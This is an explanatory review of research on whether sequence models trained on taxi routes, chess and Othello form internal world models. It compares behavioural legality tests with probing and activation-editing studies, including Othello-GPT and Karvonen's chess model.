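# World models in sequence models: why behavioural tests and interpretability findings disagree

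## What is claimed, and the two ways of testing it

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word in a text, move in a game or turn on a car's route. Some of these networks seem to form an internal representation of the situation the sequence describes, such as the positions of the pieces on a board, and of how each move changes it. Researchers call such a representation a world model, though they disagree about what else the term should require. Since 2021 they have looked for world models mostly in small networks trained on a single game or map, where the right answer is known exactly, and their results conflict.

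Behavioural and interpretability studies have reached conflicting conclusions about the same model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a string of compass directions. The models' top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. But the street map implied by their generated routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of one of these models and reported a highly faithful map of Manhattan inside it.

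These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the first comes from the model's outputs and the second from its internals. A much smaller city makes it easier to see how both could be true.

### A street with four corners

In a simple example, a taxi drives along a street with four corners, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. It starts at corner 1 and moves one corner at a time, east (E) or west (W). Only E is legal at corner 1, only W is legal at corner 4, and both are legal at corners 2 and 3. The routes E and E E W both end at corner 2.

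A sequence model for this street would receive only thousands of such strings of letters, with no separate information that corners exist or that there are four. At each point in a string, it outputs a probability for every possible next item, or token, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is called next-token prediction.

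The state is the situation that the moves so far have produced, which here is the corner where the taxi stands. Vafa and colleagues describe worlds of this kind as deterministic finite automata, written W = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is a finite set of states, Σ is the set of tokens (here the moves), q₀ is the starting state, and δ is the transition rule, which takes a state and a token and returns the new state. Illegal moves lead to a "reject" state, which no later move can leave, and F contains every other state. For the street, q₀ = 1, δ(2, E) = 3 and δ(4, E) = reject.

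Chess and Othello fit this description, with board positions as states. So does Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in the taxi data. Vafa and colleagues include the destination in the state because it determines when the ride may end, which brings the number of states to about 21 million. Most of what people write about has no such finite list of states, and Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation.

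A behavioural test looks only at a model's outputs. The simplest one checks whether the predicted next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which identifies exactly which next moves are legal after every legal sequence has fully recovered the automaton. Getting this nearly right is much weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that confuses corners 2 and 3 will still name the right legal moves at both. Its mistake shows only over two moves, because E E is legal from corner 2 but runs off the end of the street from corner 3.

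The same paper gives a more extreme example, a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A program that always picks each column with equal probability has no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 disks high, its move is legal in more than 99% of states.

### Reading the state from inside

The alternative is to open the model. For each position in the sequence, a transformer carries a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues studied), through a stack of layers (48 in that model). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write out what each layer does. Leaving aside some rescaling, it comes to two additions:

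h ← h + Attn(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

Here h is the vector. The attention step, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Layers only add to h, and this running total is called the residual stream. What an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless a later addition cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts h into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream is therefore the natural place to look for any representation of "the taxi is at corner 2" in a model of the four-corner street.

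The standard tool for looking inside the model is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. Researchers run the trained model on many routes and save h at a chosen layer after each move. They label each saved vector with the true corner, which they can work out from δ. Then, without changing the model, they fit a linear probe, which consists of a matrix A and a vector b chosen so that Ah + b gives one score per corner, with the highest score for the correct corner. Finally, they count how often the highest-scoring corner is correct on routes not used for fitting. Other probes add one or two hidden layers, which lets them read information that is encoded nonlinearly.

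A probe can learn part of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations, which is why researchers use control probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a nonsense task in which every word in the vocabulary had a randomly drawn tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

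| Probe | Real task | Random-tag task | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

On the real task alone the two probes look equally good. But the probe with a hidden layer could have learned almost any labelling, so its 97.3% says little about ELMo. (The linear probe memorised a fair amount too.)

A common control in studies of games and maps is to run the same probe on an untrained network with random parameters. When Vafa and colleagues did this for Manhattan, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time in the model trained on random walks through the city and 10% of the time in the untrained network, so the higher accuracy came from training.

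*What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds a check on the input. If an equally simple function can read the state straight from the input, finding the state inside the network is no evidence of what the network has learned. The four-corner street would fail this check, because the corner number is just 1 plus the number of Es minus the number of Ws in the input.

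When a probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to find it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reasonably treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent.

### Present is not the same as used

Suppose the probe succeeds and the controls look good. It still doesn't follow that the model uses what the probe found. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three intermediate values:

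i + j,  i + j + k,  k

The output layer multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results, so the output is the middle value. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the left-hand value, but deleting that value would not change the output. The network therefore does not get its output by first adding i and j and then adding k, even though the probe result suggests that it does.

A probe can also recover information that did not help a trained network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. In the simplest network, a probe still identified the tense of new sentences 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% after training on mixed tenses and 50% by guessing. Much of this information came from the networks'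 ready-made word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

The taxi models were trained from scratch, so that leak doesn't affect them. However, Ravichander and colleagues also added properties to synthetic data as pure noise, and the networks still encoded them well above chance.

An intervention tests for use directly, by editing the activations and watching the output. Say the taxi is at corner 3, where both moves are legal. Let u₃ be the average residual-stream vector at corner 3 minus the average over all corners, and define u₄ in the same way for corner 4. At one layer, researchers replace h with

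h + αu₄ − βu₃

where α and β set the strength of the edit, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If those layers take the taxi's position from this part of the vector, the probability of E should collapse, because the street ends at corner 4.

Interventions need controls as much as probes do, since a large enough edit in any direction will disturb the output. Beckmann and colleagues intervened on the taxi model by shifting the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the model's next move was the one that reaches the destination from the new position. The model made that move in 8.0% of cases when the edit used the features of randomly chosen intersections, and never without an edit.

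Researchers can also remove information instead of replacing it. If a probe reads a yes-or-no property along a direction w, then h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w is the vector h with its component along w removed. Barez and colleagues caution that this removal may leave the model's behaviour unchanged because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. An edit that does produce the expected behaviour is also hard to interpret, because it can affect several features at once and work by an unintended path. They regard a successful edit as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of how the model works. That distinction seems right, and it matters for the taxi model because the whole dispute there is about what happens when the model goes wrong.

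### Four questions in one phrase

"Has a world model" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind:

- Is the state encoded?
- Are the transitions encoded?
- Does the model use them?
- Does it use them reliably?

A probe with proper controls can largely settle whether a network encodes the current state, but not whether it represents the transitions between states. A network could recount all the Es and Ws after every move and always get the right corner without representing any link between corner 2 and corner 3. Li and colleagues deliberately leave transitions out of their definition of a world model and require only a representation of the current state. In reinforcement learning, where programs use a model of their environment to plan ahead, the term normally covers the effects of actions as well.

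Interventions test whether a network uses its encoded world model. They give much weaker evidence about whether that model is reliable, because researchers usually run them on a limited set of convenient cases. An edit that works after one move doesn't show that the position is still clearly encoded after eighty moves, or on routes unlike any in the training data. There is also no natural threshold for calling a world model reliable. Li and colleagues allow that a network may combine a world model with assorted rules of thumb, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

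Behavioural tests bear on all four questions at once, so a failure is hard to interpret. When the model makes an illegal turn, the street may be missing from its map, the model may represent the taxi's position wrongly, or the position may be correct but the later layers may not use it. Beckmann and colleagues object to the map drawn from the model's outputs because an accurate map used badly can produce the same illegal turns as an inaccurate one.

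### When the two kinds of test disagree

A behavioural test and an internal test can come out in four combinations, and each has a real or constructed example.

| | State readable inside | State not readable inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the behavioural test** | Othello model trained on synthetic games, tested by Vafa and colleagues | Random column-picker in tall Connect-4, on the legality of single moves |
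| **Fails the behavioural test** | Taxi model, on tests over whole routes | Untrained transformer: 3% legal next moves, 10% on the probe |

The subject here is the two combinations in which the tests disagree, top right and bottom left.

A model's cell in the table can change with the pair of tests used. When tested on single moves, the taxi model belongs at the top left with the Othello model. The column-picker drops out of the top row when a test includes move sequences long enough to fill a column. A stricter behavioural test will therefore remove some of the disagreements, but it can't remove all of them. Li and colleagues point out that a program could correctly predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

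In most of the experiments since 2021 that produced a real disagreement, researchers can read the board or the map from the activations, but the model still makes illegal moves (bottom left).

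## 2021 to 2023: board positions are found inside game-playing models

The first evidence was behavioural and came from chess. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained transformers on records of chess games and checked whether the moves they predicted were legal. The notation they used writes each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, with one token per square. For example, f1b5 means that the piece on f1 moves to b5, so the record of a move doesn't show which type of piece is moving.

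This notation let the researchers test how well the model tracked the board without using a probe. They fed it the first part of a game and the starting square of the next move, then took its top prediction for the ending square. Suppose White has a bishop on f1 and a pawn on g2. If the model predicts g1, it is probably not tracking which piece is on f1, because bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it is probably not tracking the pawn.

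The main model had 12 layers and about 85 million parameters. Toshniwal and colleagues tested it on 1,000 positions, each at least 51 moves into a game whose opening part was not in the training data. They prompted it with the piece the player moved next, and separately with another piece that could legally have moved.

| Training games | Legal ending square, piece actually moved | Legal ending square, another piece |
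|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

The second task is harder partly because the model learned from real games, where moves have a purpose, and the other piece often has no sensible move. When the model was trained on 200,000 games, only 4 of its illegal predictions for other pieces were moves that type of piece cannot make. Another 26 passed through an occupied square, and 49 left the player's own king in check. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid such moves by imitating its training games, without learning a general rule.

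Another version of the model was trained with the letter for the piece type added to a random 15% of moves. Given a game and the letter N, for knight, this model should name a square with a knight that can move. It was right 100% of the time for the type of piece that moved next in the game and 99.6% of the time for other types. Working out where a piece could go was evidently harder than finding it, since the same model named a legal destination only 93.1% of the time when given a piece other than the one that moved next.

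### Othello-GPT

All of this evidence came from the model's outputs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea by looking for the board position in a model's activations. They used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise.

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore recolour discs several squares away, and a disc's colour depends on the moves made since it was placed.

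Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention step) and a residual stream of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are occupied from the start. The input does not indicate that the squares form a grid or that the discs have colours.

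Li and colleagues trained one version on 80% of about 140,500 championship games from two online collections, and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. On new games of the same kind, the championship model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the synthetic model's 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The training data differed in both amount and style, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

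To test whether memorised games could explain the low error rate, the researchers trained a new model on 20 million synthetic games, none of which began with C5. Black has four possible first moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4), so this removed a quarter of the game tree. On games it could not have seen, the new model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

That rules out memorised sequences, but it only mildly tests how the network handles unfamiliar positions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may have occurred in training. The four openings are also rotations or reflections of one another, and the withheld games were still ordinary random games.

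The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

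The probe's hidden layer hardly helps on the untrained network, so the probe isn't simply computing the board from the moves. Most of the improvement comes from what the trained network has computed. The disc colours are the important part of this result because they can't be read straight from the input, whereas an outer square is known to be full once its token has appeared.

### Editing the board

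To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time in its activations:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and used the probe to read the board, B. They then chose a target board, B′, which differed from B in one square.
2. At the fourth layer, they took the activation vector x for the latest move and adjusted it in small steps until the probe read B′.
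3. They ran the next layer. Because the vectors for earlier moves were unchanged, this layer could partly restore the old board, so they adjusted its output as well, and continued in this way to the last layer.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on B′.

Each small step in the second stage is

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p(x) is the probe's reading of the board, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step.

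If N moves are legal on the edited board B′, the score compares them with the network's N most probable moves and counts as errors both the illegal moves on the network's list and the legal moves missing from it. Across 1,000 edits to boards that could occur in a legal game, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Because the two lists have the same length, every illegal move displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 edits.

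A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average for these fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized the right moves for these boards. Its later layers must be applying something like the rules of Othello to whatever board the activations encode, at least when the board differs from a real one in a single square.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy in which a crow outside a window can hear an Othello game but not see it, and calls out legal moves. Someone inspects the crow's perch and rearranges the board position laid out there. When the crow returns, it calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

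The experiment used no edit as its baseline. An equally large edit in a random direction would have been a stricter control, but I doubt the difference matters much here, because a random edit would hardly ever produce the exact list of legal moves for a chosen board.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT linearly encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The network predicts both players' moves, so a direction in its activations that corresponds to black on one turn corresponds to white on the next, unless a player has to pass. This explains why the earlier linear probes for black and white failed, a result that had suggested the network stored the board in a complicated nonlinear form.

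Let m be +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then the product

c = m × t

A linear probe can read m or t separately, but it can't multiply them. A probe with a hidden layer can, which explains why it succeeded. Nanda and colleagues kept the same network and changed only the labels:

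| Method | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Most common content of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with one hidden layer, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edit. Instead of making repeated small adjustments, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream, which they had to do at several layers for the edit to work. Changing the owner of a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Removing a disc left an average of 0.02, compared with 2.73.

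The opening of a game has few enough discs to follow such an edit by hand. Letters label the rows from top to bottom, and digits label the columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against E5 and turns it black. It is now white's turn, so E4 is "mine", while C5, D4, D5 and E5 are "yours". An edit then changes D5 from "yours" to "mine".

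| White's move | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Legal, traps D4 | Legal, traps D4 |
| E6 | Legal, traps E5 | Legal, traps E5 |
| C6 | Legal, traps D5 | Illegal |
| B5 | Illegal | Legal, traps C5 |
| D3 | Illegal | Legal, traps D4 |
| F5 | Illegal | Legal, traps E5 |

C6 becomes illegal because the disc it would have trapped is now white. The same disc gives white a new anchor, so white can trap C5 from above, D4 from the left and E5 from below. If the network bases its predictions on the encoded board, its five most probable moves should now be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No legal game can produce this position, because after black's first move there are always four black discs and one white.

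Nanda and colleagues also found a direction that encodes whether the latest move flipped a disc. Subtracting that direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. This is the closest these studies came to finding the transitions between states as well as the states. But the network has only 8 layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it can't update a single board move by move through a whole game, as a person would. It has to compute the current board from the list of moves within those layers, and research in 2024 suggested that it does so with many local rules.

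### Where the board has less influence

The encoded board doesn't account for everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the complete board first became readable with the layer where the correct legal moves first appeared. From about move 30, the moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the board. This remained true when they required only the squares that made those moves legal to be readable. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game.

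Late in the game most squares are full and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a simpler calculation may often be enough. But the network still uses its internal board, since editing it after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses more than one in the same game. They couldn't tell whether it tracks the late board less closely because it has another method, or developed the other method because it has difficulty tracking the late board.

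The probability the network gives to illegal moves also rises as the game goes on. Cao and colleagues added it up over 1,000 games and found that it reached 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the top prediction. The network would make illegal moves more often if its moves were sampled from its probabilities than if it always chose the most probable one.

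Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks with one to eight layers and looked at how the effect of an edit depends on the layer and the stage of the game. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although the linear probe was most accurate there, at 99.5%. The network seems to have already used the board information by that point.

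The smallest network in Hazineh and colleagues' study, with one layer and one attention head, still made legal predictions about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board fairly well from single-layer networks, with accuracy similar to the 90.8% at the first layer of the large network, but editing the board representation didn't change the networks' predictions in the expected way. This suggests that the representation was present but not used, though the evidence is limited because an edit after the only layer can affect only the final conversion into probabilities. The researchers also averaged each comparison over only 50 games.

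### Seven language models

These results all came from small networks built for the purpose. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven existing language-model designs: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained each on the championship and synthetic games, with and without prior training on language.

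With the full synthetic set, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With the full championship set, the models without prior language training had error rates between 3.6% and 5.7%. Prior training on language usually made little difference or worsened the results. The legal-move result therefore holds for more than one model design.

The evidence about the board itself is less convincing. Yuan and Søgaard report "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding", which they explain as the ability of a model trained only on moves to identify the right board positions, but their experiment compares models with one another. They gave two models the same games, took the vectors from each model's final layer, and fitted a linear map W to bring one set of vectors as close as possible to the other. In the unsupervised version, they fitted W without using information about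 which vectors came from the same point in a game. They then measured the cosine similarity of the matched vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

This measures how similarly two models represent a game, not how accurate either model's board is. The highest similarity was 97.2%, between Bart and Mistral, and other pairs scored as low as 69.2%. The models compared were trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, where the 97.2% occurred, Bart's top prediction after that much training was illegal 31.7% of the time and Mistral's 34.4%. So two models can have very similar activations without either reliably predicting legal moves, perhaps because both record the same list of moves. Yuan and Søgaard regard their results as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. I think they are weaker, because the probes compared the activations with the true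 board and the edits tested whether the network used it.

### Whole games and unusual games

Nearly all the legality scores in these studies measure a single prediction made after a correct game history. If the model makes a mistake, the test discards it and continues with the real game, so mistakes can't build up. Yuan and Søgaard also had their models produce two moves in a row. For the models without language training, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 5.5% on the full synthetic set, and to between 21.9% and 28.1% on the championship set. Two independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of error, would give an error rate of only about 10%. The unfamiliar format may explain part of the increase.

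None of the studies checked whether a model gives the same continuations for two move sequences that lead to the same board, as it should if it represents the board consistently. When Vafa and colleagues ran such tests in 2024, the Othello model trained on synthetic games did well, but the one trained on championship games did not.

The tests also left out unusual legal games, because the test games came from the same source as the training games. How much this overstates a model's ability depends on how varied the source is. With 20,000 training games, all of Yuan and Søgaard's models made fewer illegal predictions on championship games than on random ones. For GPT-2 without language training, 17.7% of predictions were illegal on championship games and 26.8% on random ones. Strong players choose from a narrower range of moves, so a model can probably avoid many illegal moves by predicting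 common ones. In chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reported that even seemingly reliable models were easier to force into illegal moves after random legal openings.

The edits to unreachable boards test what the network's later layers do with an altered board supplied to them, so they don't fill this gap. In a strange but legal game, the network must first work out the board from the moves, and it can fail at that step even if its later layers would have handled the correct board perfectly.

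## 2024: a chess model on random positions, and Othello rules learned piece by piece

The clearest evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board came from the version trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that the same methods had given poor results for human games. He suspected that the human dataset was too small, and tested this with chess. He downloaded 16 million real games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set.

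Karvonen trained two transformers, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Their only input was the ordinary written record of each game (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), one character at a time. The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the larger one's 99.8%. Memorised games can't explain this, since by the tenth turn none of the 100 games in a random sample matched any game in the training data.

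Linear probes had to choose among 13 possible contents for each square. They were right for 99.1% of squares in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. On a 64-square board, that is an average of 0.58 wrong squares for the smaller network and 0.26 for the larger one, so even in the larger network the probes could make a mistake on up to about a quarter of boards.

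Karvonen also edited the network's internal board. In 5,000 positions, he picked a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the residual stream, and sampled five new moves. Without the edit, about 41% of the moves were legal on a board without the piece. With it, the figure rose to 90.4% for the smaller network and 92.0% for the larger one. Training on 16 million real games is therefore enough to produce an internal board that the network uses. The edits were imprecise, though, and in one example removing a pawn also made the network's other pawns harder to read.

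### Imitating a weak player

Lichess records include each player's Elo rating, a measure of strength based on past results. A network that predicts human moves can benefit from estimating this rating, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. Karvonen trained a probe to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time in the larger network and 69.3% of the time in an untrained network of the same size.

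He then averaged the network's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a skill vector. Adding this vector to the activations should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should weaken its play.

Each network played 5,000 games per condition against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish 16, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 Elo. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win.

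| Network and start | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The collapse after random moves looks like a sign of shallow learning, and in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a post about the same work, Karvonen raises that possibility himself. His alternative is that the network was predicting weak players. If r stands for the players' strength, an ideal predictor of human moves would compute

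P(move | game) = Σᵣ P(r | game) × P(move | position, r)

Twenty random moves look like terrible chess, so P(r | game) shifts almost entirely to weak players, and the most probable next move becomes a weak one. Even a network that represented the board perfectly would play badly here, because it would correctly predict bad moves. The skill probe supports this explanation, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill.

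### What the skill vector doesn't restore

Some of the evidence for this explanation is good. Subtracting the skill vector in normal games lowered the larger network's win rate more than the random moves did, so a shift towards weak play can cause a drop that large. Bad luck in the starting positions is an unlikely cause, because random moves should favour each side about equally often and so pull the win rate towards 50%, not down to 16%.

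The 99.4% result is less convincing than it looks because the probe had only two labels to choose from, and games with random openings are unlike the games either label was based on.

The edit also restores only 26.5 of the 52.9 percentage points that the larger network lost, and 15.6 of the 33.9 that the smaller one lost. These figures slightly overstate the recovery, because the skill vector improves normal games too. When the edit is applied to both kinds of game, the larger network still does 29.1 points worse after random openings than in normal games, and the smaller one does 23.5 points worse.

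The edit may explain part of the remaining loss. Karvonen calculated the skill vector from turns 25 to 35 of real games, added the same vector at every character, and chose its strength and the layers to edit through a limited search. But the network may also have tracked the board less accurately in strange positions, or had trouble finding good moves even when it tracked the board correctly. He tested the board probes on ordinary games. Testing them after random openings would show how much of the remaining loss comes from errors in tracking the board.

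The skill vector may also carry information about more than skill. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, found a similar problem in Othello. He generated games in which each simulated player had a favourite corner and chose the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time. A probe recovered the favourite corner from the trained network with 99% accuracy. However, when Baldwin edited the activations along the probe's direction, the network's representation of the board also changed, and he never completely reversed the network's corner preference. If the skill vector in chess has similar side effects, some of the improvement may not come from changing the network's estimate of the player's skill.

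Imitating weak players can explain a chess model's weak moves, which is a good reason not to judge its world model by its win rate. But imitation can't explain illegal moves, including those that later tests provoked in chess models after random openings, because even the weak players' moves in the Lichess records are legal.

### One neuron and three squares

The network's illegal moves may arise because it assembles its board from rules that are usually, but not always, right. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, after examining individual neurons in the Othello-GPT trained on random games.

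A neuron is one unit of a layer's MLP step, and each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 of them. Each neuron reads the residual stream h and adds something to it:

a = g(w·h + b), then h ← h + av

Training sets the vectors w and v and the number b. The function g is close to zero for negative inputs, so the neuron adds almost nothing unless h contains enough of the pattern w. It works like a rule that adds v if the pattern is present.

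If a player has just placed a disc on A4, at the top edge of the board, and B4 and C4 below it are occupied, neuron 421 in the second layer pushes the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The labels are from the next player's point of view, so "yours" refers to the player who just moved.

In a small example, the board has four rows, A to D, and three columns, 4 to 6. A white disc is on A5 and a black one is on A6, so black can always play A4 and trap the white disc. Black does so, and it is white's turn.

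| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Correct reading afterwards | Effect of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| White, white, black | Yours, yours, yours | Pushes all three towards "yours", correctly |
| White, white, white | Mine, mine, mine | Pushes all three towards "yours", wrongly |
| Empty, empty, black | Empty, empty, yours | None |

On the first board, the move also traps the discs on B4 and C4 against the black disc on D4. On the second, the column has no black disc at its far end, so nothing there changes colour. The neuron responds the same way to both boards because its rule depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on the colour of their discs.

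An accompanying case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, followed this neuron through 50 real-sized games. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 both belonged to the player who had just played A4. In 6, at least one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive. For B4, the case study traced the inactivity to an earlier neuron that suppresses neuron 421 when B4 has not yet appeared in the list of moves. In the other 7 games, at least one of the squares still belonged to the opponent. The neuron was active anyway and pushed the reading the wrong way, but later layers had corrected the error by the fifth of the network's eight.

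### How the rules add up

The network's final reading of a square depends on the summed effects of many neurons like this one. In the position that led to its discovery, the neuron contributed about 37% of the change in the network's reading of C4 between the first two layers. Two other neurons that also push squares below A4 towards "yours" accounted for roughly another 30% of that layer's MLP contribution.

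Sums of unreliable rules can be very accurate. If seven rules vote on a square, each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.7% of the time. Real neurons have different weights in the sum and their errors are not independent, but the same principle applies. It also suggests that the sum should go wrong on boards where several rules fail together, where adding more rules of the same kind would not help.

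Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that the attention steps do something more general, roughly copying each square's colour from earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. In 81.8% of cases, this simple account matched the colours that the probe read from the real attention output. He also found that the board at each layer was very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after that.

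Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, found a related pattern across the network's layers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features in the first layer mostly concerned corners and edges, while the central squares, whose discs change colour often, became more prominent in later layers.

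Once the network has computed the board, it must find the legal moves. Each square has between 15 and 18 arrangements of discs that make a move there legal, which differ in the direction and number of trapped discs. Lin and colleagues found single neurons that respond almost perfectly to groups of these arrangements. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of all the arrangements on the board, or 90.6% with a looser standard of accuracy. This step resembles the rule of Othello written out case by case. The rules that build the board look much more approximate, so they are the more likely source of mistakes.

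In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for rules automatically by fitting a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer.

They then switched off the neurons for one arrangement and measured the probability of the move it made legal. As a control, they measured the same move's probability in positions where a different arrangement made it legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% of controls. So these neurons help predict moves as their rules describe, but the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has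 other ways of predicting moves that their method misses.

An experiment by Maar gave evidence against the idea that each neuron implements a neat rule. He assigned neurons to rules for flipping discs, such as "flip one disc diagonally as far as C2". For a given move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activity of the others with their averages. If those rules were enough, the network should still have flipped the right discs. It did no better than when he replaced every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons remained untouched. Maar calls this only mild evidence against the account of Lin and colleagues, because he tested one narrow set of rules and could not exclude a bug in his code.

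### Evidence against a world model, or the way one works?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these neurons. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites Lin and colleagues as having shown that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented. Singh and colleagues describe the rules as grounded in a linear world model, although two of them, Karvonen and Rager, also worked on Lin and colleagues' report. Lin and colleagues say their best guess is that the network has learned a collection of independent rules, but they can't rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm.

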